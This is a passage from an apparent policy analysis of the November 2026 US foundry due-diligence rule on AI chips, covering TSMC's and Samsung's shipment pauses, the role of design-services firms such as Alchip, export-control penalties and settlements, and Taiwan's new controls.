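The packaging routes could become more important for companies in Taiwan, Japan and Germany if their temporary authorized status expires in 2027. A German start-up whose status had expired could still have TSMC package a small chip and attest to the transistor count.

Israel's position is less clear. According to 이's description, Israeli designers would lose the packaging routes because Israel belongs to Country Group D:4. But when BIS extended the AI chip controls to that group in 2023, it exempted Israel and several other close partners. If BIS's own summary is accurate and that exemption still applies, Israeli designers keep both routes. The question matters to Israeli start-ups because they cannot be authorized designers either.

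The paper explains the change as a response to front companies. Chinese investors could set up a company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into smaller ones that each stayed below the transistor limit, and have them made in Taiwan or South Korea. Calculations for chips like the H200 show that this was technically feasible. A front company in Manila could still try it if it hid its Chinese parent.

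The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the change little publicity. Its 15 November press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers only the rule's controls on data centres and does not mention foundries. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, following an executive order.

Companies also had little time to prepare. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November and it took effect three days later, whereas foundries had about two weeks in 2025. Morrison Foerster notes that a conditional 30-day grace period covers shipments already on their way. The grace period does not help customers whose wafers are partway through a manufacturing process that takes months.

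### How TSMC and Samsung responded

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers obtain US licences. The Straits Times reports that TSMC's guidance generally limits Chinese designers to its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes and bars their chips from containing HBM or requiring advanced packaging. TSMC told Reuters that it would comply with the new rules as applicable and did not comment on market rumours.

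The 28-nanometre limit follows from BIS's presumption, which does not cover TSMC's 28-nanometre process because its transistors are planar. The conditions on HBM and packaging seem to be TSMC's own precaution. Without them, a designer could try to compensate for slower dies by combining several in one package with fast memory. The result would probably use far more electricity than a modern AI chip, but it could still exceed a TPP of 4,800, and TSMC would then have shipped a restricted chip.

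TSMC is also vetting its customers more closely, with guidance that calls for checks on where they operate, their parent companies and major shareholders, their packaging firms and their shipping routes. The checks extend to orders from overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries, including some in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. By checking major shareholders, TSMC could find a Chinese investor with a large minority stake, which BIS's test of the ultimate parent can miss.

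박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, relays a *Financial Times* report that Samsung and TSMC told Chinese customers they would suspend certain deliveries until the US government granted licences. The newspaper named two of Samsung's customers: Kunlun, the AI chip business of the Chinese search company Baidu, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Samsung has stopped only some chip shipments to these customers, and the size of the suspension is unknown.

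Baidu's history with Samsung shows why BIS might worry about older processes too. In 2019 the two companies announced the first Kunlun chip, a 14-nanometre AI processor with HBM that they rated at 260 trillion operations a second. If those were 8-bit operations, the chip had a TPP of 2,080, less than half that of the A100, but it was still useful for running AI models.

The pauses may have affected some companies outside China. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese chip developers while it reviewed whether they complied. Faisal writes for a small technology site and gives no names, but the report is plausible because the new rule also covers designers in five countries that had no such restriction before, and TSMC had only three days to sort its customers.

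The South Korean industry expects to lose business. According to 이, the packaging routes mainly served small and medium-sized designers that had not obtained approved status. Samsung's foundry and the five other approved South Korean firms could offer these designers a quick way to ship without a licence. The firms remain on the list, but their attestations no longer help many of these designers.

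### Phones, televisions and cars

For a Chinese designer, the presumption now works as a licence requirement whenever a foundry ships a logic die made at 16 nanometres or below, whatever the chip's speed. This is much broader than the letter TSMC received in November 2024, which concerned AI and graphics chips at 7 nanometres and below.

Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, points to consequences for smartphone, television and car chips. Foundries introduced the 16- and 14-nanometre processes about a decade ago, and many ordinary products now use them. Apple's 2016 phone processor, which TSMC made at 16 nanometres, had 3.3 billion transistors. A Chinese television chip with that many transistors now needs a licence, even though until 18 November BIS would have accepted nine times as many.

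The foundry rule never exempted chips for having non-AI uses, although some press reports describe the change as the end of such an exemption. A phone chip passed because it had fewer than 30 billion transistors and a trusted company had packaged it, and a small AI chip could pass the same way. BIS could not easily have closed the routes only for AI chips without asking foundries to judge what each chip was for, which it had been trying to avoid since 2025.

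The effect on ordinary products now depends on how BIS handles licence applications. It formally presumes denial for most advanced chips bound for China, which would be disastrous for Chinese phone makers that design their own processors. According to 박, an industry source quoted by the *Financial Times* thought that the US government would probably license consumer phone chips, but that the delays could seriously disrupt production.

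Delays seem likely even if BIS is willing to approve these chips. BIS made its estimate of 375 more applications a year when any designer with a small chip could use the packaging routes. Now every Chinese company that designs advanced logic has to apply to BIS, and so do unvetted designers in several other countries if they want to ship to a destination that requires a licence. Phone makers usually plan a launch around a fixed date, so a licence that arrives three months late may be of little use.

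Companies in Singapore, Malaysia and the other newly added countries can also apply to join the list of approved designers. That could be slow too, because their applications will probably arrive during a rush from Taiwan, Japan and Europe before BIS's 31 December deadline.

China has warned the United States of retaliation over the new chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country could facilitate US checks on the use of AI chips and would not allow anyone to circumvent export controls.

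BIS could reduce the damage to ordinary products by restoring the packaging routes for very small chips. Groq's processor suggests a somewhat lower limit than the 10 billion transistors the Semiconductor Industry Association proposed for its exemption. The processor has a TPP of about 224 per billion transistors, so a similar chip would reach a TPP of 1,600 at about 7 billion transistors.

A limit of 7 billion transistors would let through many television and car chips made at 16 nanometres, and the foundry could check the count from the die's area. The limit would not help designers of the latest phone processors, which have about three times as many. For those, BIS would have to trust someone's account of what the chip does, or test a sample.

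## Design-services firms and their Chinese customers

Design-services firms, such as Alchip and Global Unichip (GUC) in Taiwan, turn a client's design into a layout that a foundry can manufacture, and they often order the chips from the foundry too. A foundry has trouble working out from a layout how fast a chip will run or who will use it. For many custom chips, the design-services firm already knows the speed and has a better idea of the user. BIS gave these firms no role of their own in its foundry due diligence rule, which deals with foundries, packaging firms and chip designers.

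### What a design-services firm knows

Suppose a client wants an AI processor with 65,536 arithmetic units on a 200-square-millimetre die. Each unit completes one 8-bit multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. The client tells the foundry that the chip will run at 1.5 billion cycles a second, which gives 98.3 trillion multiply-accumulates a second and a TPP of 1,573. That is just under 1,600, so the chip is outside the AI chip entries. At 1.6 billion cycles a second, the TPP would be 1,678 and the performance density 8.4, so the chip would fall under 3A090.a.

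The design-services firm needs to know the chip's target clock speed, which the foundry cannot see in the layout. The firm's engineers must place the circuits so that signals arrive within one clock cycle, and they use software to check the signal paths against the target. A target of 1.6 billion cycles per second would contradict the client's data sheet. A target of 1.5 billion would support the data sheet, but less conclusively, because engineers leave a safety margin and the client might run the finished chip faster.

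TSMC's list of GUC's services also includes HBM controllers, links that let several dies work as one, package design, heat and power simulation, and testing. A firm that does all of this for a chip knows most of what a foundry may have to guess about it.

| Question about the chip | Where a design-services firm can find the answer |
|---|---|
| How fast will it run? | The target clock speed for the layout |
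| Will it have HBM? | The memory controller and interface, which the firm may supply itself |
| Will several dies work together? | The links between dies and the package drawings |
| How many computing blocks will the client switch on? | The test program for finished chips |
| Does its power use fit the stated purpose? | The heat and power simulations |
| Who is paying for it? | The contract and the development fees |

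The development fees may be as useful as the engineering files. A 5-nanometre chip costs many millions of dollars to develop before the foundry makes the first wafer. The client pays the design-services firm for part of that work, so the firm knows which account the money came from, although the payer could be a front.

How much a design-services firm learns about a chip depends on when in the design process the client hires it. In *2026 Outlook with Dave Hwang of Alchip* (Nenni, 2026), Hwang, who runs Alchip's North American business, says clients can bring the company in at any point they want. A client with only a specification has to explain what the chip should do, while one with a finished circuit description, perhaps with some blocks encrypted, can explain much less. Even in a turnkey job, the firm may know only that it delivered the chips to the client's warehouse.

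### A second check or a way round the first

A careful design-services firm could stop a suspicious order months before the foundry sees it. Such firms have good reason to be careful, because losing access to TSMC would ruin them. GUC, for example, uses no other foundry, and TSMC owns about 35 per cent of its shares.

According to Li's October 2024 commentary *Unveiling Sophgo*, for the trade outlet DIGITIMES Asia, chip design companies feared lawsuits from TSMC and attention from the US government if anyone linked them to Huawei. After a teardown found a TSMC die in Huawei's processor, Alchip categorically denied any involvement with Huawei.

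But a client can also use a design-services firm to avoid the foundry's questions. Li reports that TSMC had become cautious about new Chinese clients, especially those with unclear backgrounds. For sensitive products such as computing and radio chips, it required detailed documents on the product's uses and supply chain before opening an account, and it rejected many applicants. Companies that could not deal with TSMC directly were increasingly turning to firms like Alchip and GUC to get their chips made there.

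Li relies on unnamed industry insiders and gives no figures, so it is unclear how many rejected companies succeeded this way. Many may have had innocent reasons for trying. TSMC has a programme under which firms such as Alchip and GUC serve customers too small for it to handle directly, so it is normal for a start-up to use one. But a client that TSMC rejected because of its unclear ownership could do the same, unless the design-services firm also checked its ownership or TSMC checked who the end customer was.

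Some questions on BIS's vetting form don't work well when the customer is a design-services firm. The question about quantity would probably have been the most useful one for Sophgo's order, but it reveals little about Alchip, which routinely places large orders. The question of whether the stated use fits the company's business is also of little help, because almost any chip fits the business of a firm that designs chips for others.

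Other questions the foundry has to answer are more useful here: whether any other party to the transaction is located or headquartered in China, whether companies with no other part in the deal are paying from third countries, and whether the invoices name anyone other than the customer. Invoices in this trade often do, so a foundry could get used to explaining away a yes to the last question.

### Who counts as the designer

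When a design-services firm places the order in its own name, the foundry has to decide which company is the "IC designer". BIS added definitions of "front-end fabricator" and "OSAT" to its regulations in January 2025, but did not add one for "IC designer". The designer could be the client, which decided what the chip should do, or the design-services firm, which drew the layout and gave it to the foundry.

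The answer can determine whether the chip needs a licence. Suppose a company in Shanghai hires a design-services firm in Taipei that qualifies as an authorized designer. Suppose also that the chip is truly below the 3A090.a thresholds and that TSMC packages it in Taiwan before it goes to China.

| Chip and period | If the Shanghai client is the designer | If the Taipei firm is the designer |
|---|---|---|
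| 20 billion transistors, until 18 November 2026 | No AI chip licence, because TSMC can attest to the count | No AI chip licence |
| 20 billion transistors, since 19 November 2026 | Licence needed | No AI chip licence, because the firm's data sheet is enough |
| 50 billion transistors, in either period | Licence needed | No AI chip licence, because the firm's data sheet is enough |

Until November 2026, the question of who counts as a chip's designer mattered only for large chips. It now matters for every Chinese client with an advanced logic chip, because BIS has closed the packaging routes to Chinese designers. A test based on the designer's location is of little help if it is unclear whether the designer is the client or the design-services firm.

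The regulations partly support the Taipei firm. The firm designs chips in the ordinary sense, and BIS's general definition of "development" includes layouts. The foundry's quarterly reports must also state how many chips it sold "to the integrated circuit designer". BIS therefore seems to have pictured the designer as the company that buys the chips from the foundry, which in a turnkey job is the design-services firm.

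Treating the client as the designer fits the rule's purpose much better. BIS wanted to make it harder for companies headquartered in China to get AI chips by ordering through others that might misstate the specifications. If a Taiwanese firm counted as the designer of every chip it laid out, a Chinese company could escape its exclusion by hiring that firm. BIS also said that companies cannot attest to the performance of chips they have not designed. That would at least disqualify a firm that merely passes an order along.

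A cautious foundry could require both companies to qualify. TSMC may already do something similar, since its November 2026 guidance extends its ownership checks to orders from intermediaries.

The uncertainty also affects larger companies. Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek design chips for other companies as well as for themselves, and all three were among BIS's first 33 approved designers, while Alchip and GUC were not. In 2024, Reuters reported that ByteDance was developing a 5-nanometre AI chip with Broadcom. If Broadcom counted as the designer of such a chip, its data sheet could overcome the presumption, and TSMC would not have to file a quarterly report on it. Broadcom would have a lot to lose by giving false figures, but a small design-services firm that earns much of its revenue from one Chinese client would be under more pressure to accept that client's account.

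The US chip industry did not press BIS to say who counts as the designer when a design-services firm is involved. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) makes seven requests about the foundry rule, and none of them addresses this question. The industry may not have raised it because the largest American companies in the business were already on the approved list.

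The presumption binds only foundries and packaging firms, which leaves another gap further along the chain. A design-services firm that takes delivery in Taiwan and then ships the chips to China can classify them by their actual performance. BIS treats a shipment that passes through one country as a shipment to its final destination, so TSMC cannot ignore a Chinese client it knows about. But if TSMC thinks the chips are for a customer in Taiwan, nobody else has to apply the presumption before the chips reach China.

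BIS could fix most of this by defining the designer as the company that specifies the chip and will sell or use it. It could also require the design-services firm to give the foundry that company's name, the target clock speed and the number of dies and memory stacks in the package. This information would reveal far less than the clients' design files, though clients might still object to sharing it.

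### Alchip and Phytium

On 8 April 2021, BIS put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List. One was Phytium, which designs processors for servers and supercomputers and was Alchip's biggest customer. Taipei Times reports that Phytium provided 39 per cent of Alchip's revenue in 2020. Alchip's revenue that year was NT$7.08 billion, so Phytium's share was about NT$2.8 billion, or roughly US$100 million.

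Alchip announced the following Tuesday that it had stopped shipments to Phytium. It said the listing could affect up to 25 per cent of its 2021 revenue. Its shares fell by nearly the daily limit of 10 per cent for four sessions in a row, from about NT$900 before the listing to NT$593, a total loss of 34.26 per cent.

The stock exchange required Alchip to publish its latest earnings because its share price had fallen. First-quarter profit had more than doubled from a year earlier, but investors were reacting to the loss of one client, and analysts did not expect Alchip to replace the revenue quickly from outside China.

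Alchip stopped the shipments before it knew whether US law required this. The company said it was still checking with its American lawyers whether its products were subject to US export regulations, and that it would get a US permit for Phytium's products if necessary. The doubt was reasonable, because an ordinary Entity List entry could leave out chips made in Taiwan, as Huawei's had in 2019. BIS closed this gap in October 2022 by attaching the stricter footnote 4 direct product rule to Phytium's entry.

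The case is good evidence that a design-services firm can act as a check, even at great cost to itself. But BIS had made the decision easy by publishing Phytium's name, so Alchip did not have to judge whether a data sheet was honest or whether the client was buying for someone else. The case also does not show that Alchip would have turned Phytium away without the listing, since it had worked for the company until that week.

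### The Li Auto driving chip

The Li Auto case depended on the chip's technical specifications, because the client was a well-known carmaker with an obvious use for it. Li Auto, a Chinese maker of electric and hybrid cars, was developing a driver-assistance processor called "Schumacher" with Alchip and planned to have TSMC make it on a 5-nanometre process. The two companies were due to send the finished design to TSMC at the end of 2024.

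TrendForce's *Taiwan’s Alchip Adjusts Chip Design for Chinese Automakers to Meet U.S. Standards* (2025) relays a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that the application for the chip was refused because of US limits on AI computing power for China. The companies were redesigning the chip by 21 January 2025. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and TrendForce does not say whether the application went to TSMC or the US government.

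The foundry due diligence rule probably did not cause the refusal, because foundries did not have to comply with it until 31 January. The Commerce Department's November 2024 letter to TSMC about AI and graphics chips is a more likely cause, since a driving chip contains a large AI processor.

Schumacher's speed is not public, but TrendForce reports that automotive chipmakers consider about 800 trillion operations a second industry-leading for driving chips. If those are 8-bit operations, such a chip has a TPP of 6,400, well above the 4,800 at which even a car chip falls under 3A090.a. To get below the limit, its designers would have to cut its speed to below 600 trillion operations a second.

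A slower chip would still have been subject to the presumption from the end of January. Li Auto could have used the packaging routes only for a 5-nanometre die smaller than about 175 square millimetres. Since November 2026, even a chip that small has needed a licence, unless Alchip counts as its designer.

The refusal was awkward for Alchip. Two months earlier, TrendForce's *Trump’s Tariff Storm Spurs Taiwan’s ASIC Firms to Seek Refuge* (2024) had reported that the company was seeking Chinese carmakers as partners because the car industry was less politically sensitive. Modern driving chips are fast enough to cross the same export-control thresholds as data-centre chips, even if the industry may be less sensitive.

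### Revenue from China and North America

Alchip depends much less on China than it did in 2020, while GUC still earned more there than anywhere else in 2024. The available figures measure slightly different things, so the direction of the change is more certain than its exact size.

| Firm | Period | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Alchip | 2020 | 39% from Phytium alone |
| Alchip | 2024, company estimate in November | About 10% from China |
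| Alchip | January to September 2025 | 83% from its North American business unit |
| GUC | January to September 2024 | 33% from China, 29% from the United States, 15% from Japan |

Most of the fall in China's share of Alchip's revenue came from growth elsewhere, rather than from export controls driving the company out of China. Alchip's revenue rose from NT$7.08 billion in 2020 to about NT$52 billion in 2024. At ten per cent of revenue, its Chinese sales in 2024 would have been about NT$5.2 billion, nearly twice what Phytium had paid in 2020. Even if all of Alchip's 2020 revenue had come from China, its Chinese sales would have fallen by only about a quarter.

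China made up about 10 per cent of Alchip's revenue in 2024 because sales outside China had grown to almost NT$47 billion. Those sales were at most NT$4.3 billion in 2020, since Phytium alone accounted for 39 per cent of revenue that year. If they had not grown, the NT$5.2 billion in Chinese sales in 2024 would have been at least 55 per cent of revenue.

Much of that growth came from American technology companies that wanted their own AI processors. Alchip works on chips for Amazon's cloud business, and TrendForce reports that it was looking for more orders from US cloud companies. Those companies gave most of their projects to Broadcom, but some worried about depending too much on one supplier. Hwang told Nenni that he expected processors for training and running AI models in the cloud to be the fastest-growing part of the market. He cited a forecast that sales of custom AI chips would rise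 from about $13 billion in 2024 to more than $150 billion in 2030.

Export controls still mattered, because they made Chinese orders riskier just as Alchip had better alternatives. The company said in November 2024 that its Chinese revenue was fairly low and that it had no need to take unnecessary risks. Without the American orders, it might have accepted more risk. Its engineers are also in short supply, which Hwang called its biggest challenge in 2025. If a team spends a year on a Chinese chip that never gets approval, it loses time it could have spent on a chip for an American cloud company.

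China's demand for AI chips rose rapidly in these years, and Alchip could probably have sold much more there without the export controls, though its accounts cannot show how much more.

GUC had less reason to leave. According to TrendForce, its main Chinese clients used older processes for consumer products, and it had no Chinese customers for chips with HBM. The foundry rule mostly doesn't restrict such business. Part of the growth in GUC's American demand in late 2024 came from cryptocurrency companies and had little to do with export controls. A large share of revenue from China is therefore weak evidence that a design-services firm is helping Chinese companies get restricted chips.

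Alchip is much more exposed to the rule, since 89 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from chips made on 2- to 7-nanometre processes. Foundries must presume that all such chips are AI chips. Most of Alchip's clients are American and many can vouch for their own designs, but Alchip would have to rebut the presumption for almost any new client that BIS had not vetted.

### Chinese design-services firms and the November 2026 rule

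China has its own design-services firms. Li names VeriSilicon and Brite Semiconductor, both in Shanghai, which help smaller companies get access to foundries. These firms can still lay out chips for TSMC or Samsung to make, but as Chinese companies they cannot vouch for the chips.

These firms, by contrast, would benefit if BIS treated the client as the designer. If a German start-up hires VeriSilicon to lay out a harmless chip, the start-up can vouch for the chip only if it counts as the designer. If BIS treats VeriSilicon as the designer, the foundry has to presume that the chip is an AI chip, and since November 2026 it cannot use the transistor count to show otherwise. Foreign clients would then have good reason to hire a Taiwanese firm instead.

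Alchip, GUC and VeriSilicon do not appear to have commented publicly on the November 2026 rule as of early December. But the pause in some of TSMC's and Samsung's shipments could affect any design-services firm with a Chinese client, because the firm may have finished its work and still be unable to deliver the chips.

Analysts quoted in SETN's *美祭黃仁勳條款管制出口 7台廠影響一次看* expect the rule to cause some short-term uncertainty over supply-chain checks but to have little real effect on Taiwan's chip industry. They think TSMC and the packaging company ASE will benefit from their strong compliance. This forecast seems plausible for large companies with mostly American customers, but it applies less to a small design-services firm with several Chinese clients, which could lose a much larger part of its business.

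The rule could bring Chinese design-services firms new work as well as losses. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reports that several Chinese AI chip companies were still using TSMC's and Samsung's supply chains before the rule, and predicts that China's own foundries will benefit from it. A company that moves its chip from TSMC to SMIC has to redo much of the layout for SMIC's process. Brite is well placed to do this work because SMIC is its main foundry and a shareholder.

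## Penalties for companies that let restricted chips through

Under a standard called strict liability, BIS can fine a company for shipping a restricted chip without a licence even if the company made an honest mistake. BIS has to show that the company made the shipment, that US law covered the goods and that the goods needed a licence.

In a criminal case, prosecutors also have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) explains that wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in criminal fines, even when the goods come from a factory outside the United States. A company can pay far more, because courts can also set a fine at twice the gain from the crime and order the company to forfeit the proceeds.

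A design-services firm can be liable even if it never exports anything. US rules prohibit causing or aiding another company's violation. They also prohibit giving BIS false information through someone else. Both prohibitions could apply if a firm gave TSMC a data sheet that its engineers knew was wrong and TSMC passed the figures on to BIS.

### What a company has to know

Knowledge can still matter in a civil case because some rules apply only to a company that knows certain facts. For example, the direct product rule for Huawei applies only if the company has "knowledge" of Huawei's part in the deal, and ignored warning signs count towards a finding of knowledge.

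Suppose a foundry's sales staff questioned how a small customer could use a million large dies, and an engineer noticed that the layout resembled an old Huawei chip. Neither fact would prove much alone. But if managers knew of both and shipped the dies without asking the customer anything, BIS could argue that the foundry knew enough to be penalized.

BIS could bring two kinds of case over the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo:

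- It could treat them as chips for Huawei. This would cover every shipment, whatever the chip's speed, but BIS would have to show that TSMC knew of Huawei's involvement or deliberately avoided finding out.
- It could treat them as restricted AI chips for a Chinese customer. TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese, so Huawei would not matter. But this case might not cover shipments before 17 November 2023, when the AI chip controls were narrower.

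The second case looks easier to prove for the 2024 deliveries.

### How large the fine can be

The maximum civil fine for each violation is the greater of two amounts:

Maximum fine = a fixed sum (about $375,000 in 2025) or 2 × the value of the transaction

For advanced chips, the second amount is usually greater. At $10,300 a wafer, it exceeds the fixed sum once a shipment has more than about 18 wafers.

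SemiAnalysis estimates Sophgo's orders at $500 million, which would make the maximum penalty $1 billion, in line with what Reuters reported as possible in April 2025. This assumes that every shipment needed a licence. The maximum would drop to $500 million if half the orders fell outside the AI chip controls and BIS could not prove that TSMC knew about Huawei.

BIS's penalty guidelines start from a lower figure in most cases. They distinguish between ordinary and egregious violations, and between companies that report themselves and those that do not. For $500 million of illegal sales, the starting points would be:

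| Type of violation | The company disclosed it | The company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to $250 million | Up to $500 million |
| Egregious | Up to $500 million | Up to $1 billion |

BIS then adjusts the figure for things like cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance programme. TSMC told the US government about the dies in October 2024, but a company gets the reduction for disclosure only if it reports the violation before the government learns of it from someone else. It is not publicly known whether TSMC did.

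Even a $1 billion fine would be only about ten days of TSMC's 2024 profit. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which would be much worse for a foundry that needs American machines and spare parts. But doing this to TSMC would also cut off Nvidia's and Apple's chips, so BIS would be very unlikely to do it.

### The inquiry into TSMC

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that BIS had charged TSMC, settled with it or closed its inquiry. TSMC said in April 2025 that it was cooperating.

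BIS usually begins a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter. According to Claims Journal, the letter usually gives the dates and value of the alleged violations and the formula for the penalty, and the company has 30 days to respond. BIS often publishes these letters only when it settles a case, so TSMC could have received one without the public knowing. BIS generally has five years from a violation to bring a civil case, which gives it until 2028 for shipments made in 2023.

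Politics may also be slowing the case. In March 2025, TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States, and the US and Taiwanese governments went on to negotiate a trade agreement. A large fine during those talks would have been awkward for both governments.

TSMC said in its 2024 annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products and how, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). It warned that this makes it harder to prevent unintended uses.

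This is true of a finished chip that passes through three resellers. It is a weaker defence for the Sophgo order, because TSMC knew the die size, the number of wafers and the customer's nationality, and could have asked for more information before accepting the order. Companies also write such passages partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so they tend to describe risks broadly.

### Four settlements

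Four concluded cases give some idea of what companies pay in practice.

| Company and year | What it sold | Value of sales | What it knew | Penalty | Penalty as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard disk drives to Huawei | Over $1.1 billion | The buyer was Huawei, but it thought the rule did not cover its drives | $300 million | About 27% |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip design tools to a Chinese military university | About $45 million | Staff in China knew that the buyer was using another name | About $140 million | About 310% |
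| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking machines to SMIC | About $126 million | The buyer was SMIC | About $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch, 2026 | Sensors and software to Huawei | $72.4 million | The buyer was Huawei, but it misread the rule | $36.2 million | 50% |

Cadence, an American company, makes software and hardware for designing chips. It pleaded guilty to conspiracy over sales to the National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015 for its work on supercomputers. Cadence's staff in China knew that the university was ordering under another organisation's name, and one of them told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. Cadence also passed technology to Phytium, the supercomputer chip designer that had been Alchip's biggest customer. The $140 million is so large compared with the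 sales because it includes criminal and civil penalties.

In August 2020, a compliance employee at Bosch, the German engineering company, wrongly advised its sensor business that sensors with less than 25 per cent American content needed no licence. The employee had confused the rule on American content with the direct product rule, which depends on the machines that make the product. Bosch made 109 illegal sales over the next four years. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), the company had over 400,000 employees but only one person in its US compliance team whose main job was advising on US export controls.

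Bosch received several warnings from its suppliers. In September 2020 a packaging firm wrote that its machines probably brought Bosch's products under the rule, and asked Bosch to certify whether any were going to Huawei. Bosch sent a general assurance that it was complying with US law. The packaging firm replied that this did not address the new rule, and Bosch took no further action.

In June 2023, a chip manufacturer that Bosch was considering as a supplier told Bosch that none of the manufacturer's chips could go to Huawei without permission, and cited Seagate's $300 million fine. Bosch's compliance staff wrongly dismissed this as the manufacturer's internal policy, and the head of the sensor business called the manufacturer an unsuitable supplier. Two existing suppliers asked Bosch for certificates that their chips would not go to companies with a footnote 1 listing. Bosch employees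 repeatedly signed these certificates, and later said they had not realised that Huawei had such a listing.

Bosch's fine was exactly half the value of its unlicensed sales, which fits the guidelines for an ordinary violation that the company itself reports. Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) confirms that Bosch disclosed the sales and cooperated. The Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute and put Bosch's pre-tax profit on the sales at $11.4 million, so the fine was more than three times that profit.

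TSMC would pay $250 million on $500 million of sales at Bosch's rate, and $1 billion at Applied Materials' rate. But these cases are an imperfect guide, because all four sellers knew who their customer was. BIS has not yet published a settlement with a foundry whose customer deceived it about the final buyer.

In November 2026 the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said that monetary penalties for export violations had increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, and that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations. The departments did not give the amounts they compared. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that pending legislation could raise fines further.

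### Taiwan as a second enforcer

US officials need Taiwan's help to search an office in Hsinchu or arrest its managers. Taiwanese prosecutors can do both, but until recently they had few laws they could use against someone who sent AI chips to China.

Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export blacklist in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies now need government permission to do business with them. The listing came too late to affect the Sophgo dies, which TSMC had stopped shipping in 2024, and it did not cover other Chinese customers. Sending AI chips to China without permission was not in itself a crime in Taiwan, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (2026). When the authorities made their first known detentions of suspected AI chip smugglers in May 2026, they had to rely on charges of falsifying documents.

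On 16 October 2026, Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed that the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of controlled exports. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that smugglers would face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both. These penalties come from the existing Foreign Trade Act, so the main change is the list of goods. Kung gave no start date. On 4 November, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) still described Taiwan's alignment with the US direct product rule, agreed in its trade deal with Washington, as a plan.

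Taiwan can already prosecute some chip cases. According to Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026), prosecutors in New Taipei indicted ten people in October 2026, accusing them of routing restricted military-grade chips to China through Hong Kong. The chips came from two American companies.

The new controls could matter a lot for design-services firms in Taiwan because BIS's presumption does not bind these firms, while the controls would apply to any exporter. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) requires exporters of listed goods to get a permit and truthfully declare the end user and intended use, and bars them from changing either without permission.

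Although the fine is tiny for a large company, the prospect of prison could make individual managers more careful. But if Taiwan sets a limit on processing power, as one person familiar with the discussions expected, its controls would also depend on customers being honest about a custom chip's speed.

### Better checks or fewer customers

The Bosch case is good evidence that fines can make other companies check more carefully. A chip manufacturer learned from Seagate's fine, explained the rule to a potential customer and insisted on it even though this risked losing the customer's business. But paperwork has limits, since Bosch's other suppliers collected signed certificates that turned out to be false.

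Strict liability also gives a foundry a reason to refuse uncertain orders, because it can't be fined for an order it refuses. Careful checks make a violation less likely and can reduce the fine, but the foundry can still be fined if the customer deceives it.

A foundry's financial incentive to refuse an order depends heavily on how busy it is. Suppose TSMC receives an order worth $5 million and earns a gross margin of 56 per cent, its average in 2024. Its gross profit would be $2.8 million, while the maximum fine is $10 million. If the fine is its only concern, TSMC should accept the order unless it sees more than a 28 per cent chance of paying the maximum. But if its factory is full, it can sell the same wafers to another customer, so refusing costs almost nothing. TSMC had spare 7-nanometre capacity in 2023, so turning down Sophgo would have reduced its profit.

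A foundry that is unsure about an order can ask BIS or apply for a licence, but this has become harder. The law firm Miller & Chevalier found that BIS had become slower to process licence applications and less engaged with the public (*BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) likewise describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement while engaging less with industry. Higher fines and slower answers will push firms towards refusing customers, especially small ones whose orders do not justify months of legal work.

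In response to the November 2026 rule, TSMC began checking ownership more closely, which should catch some front companies. It also reportedly limited HBM and advanced packaging for older chips, which probably turns away some lawful orders.

BIS could promise not to fine a foundry that had verified a customer's ownership, tested sample chips and reported the order in advance, unless the foundry had reason to doubt the results. This would encourage foundries to check customers instead of refusing them. A signed certificate alone should not be enough, because a dishonest customer would sign it. Testing samples would take the foundry time and money, but it would let an honest customer prove what its chip can do.

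## What the checks have changed and what they miss

TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo in October 2024, but Huawei still made more AI processors in 2025 than the year before. Huawei had a stock of more than 2 million TSMC dies, and the new checks did not apply to dies already in China. The checks should therefore affect Huawei mainly from 2026, as that stock runs out.

### How long the TSMC dies lasted

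Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly the 910B, which uses one die. For 2025 they forecast 805,000, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. Those processors would contain about 1.46 million dies, bringing the two-year total to about 2 million dies.

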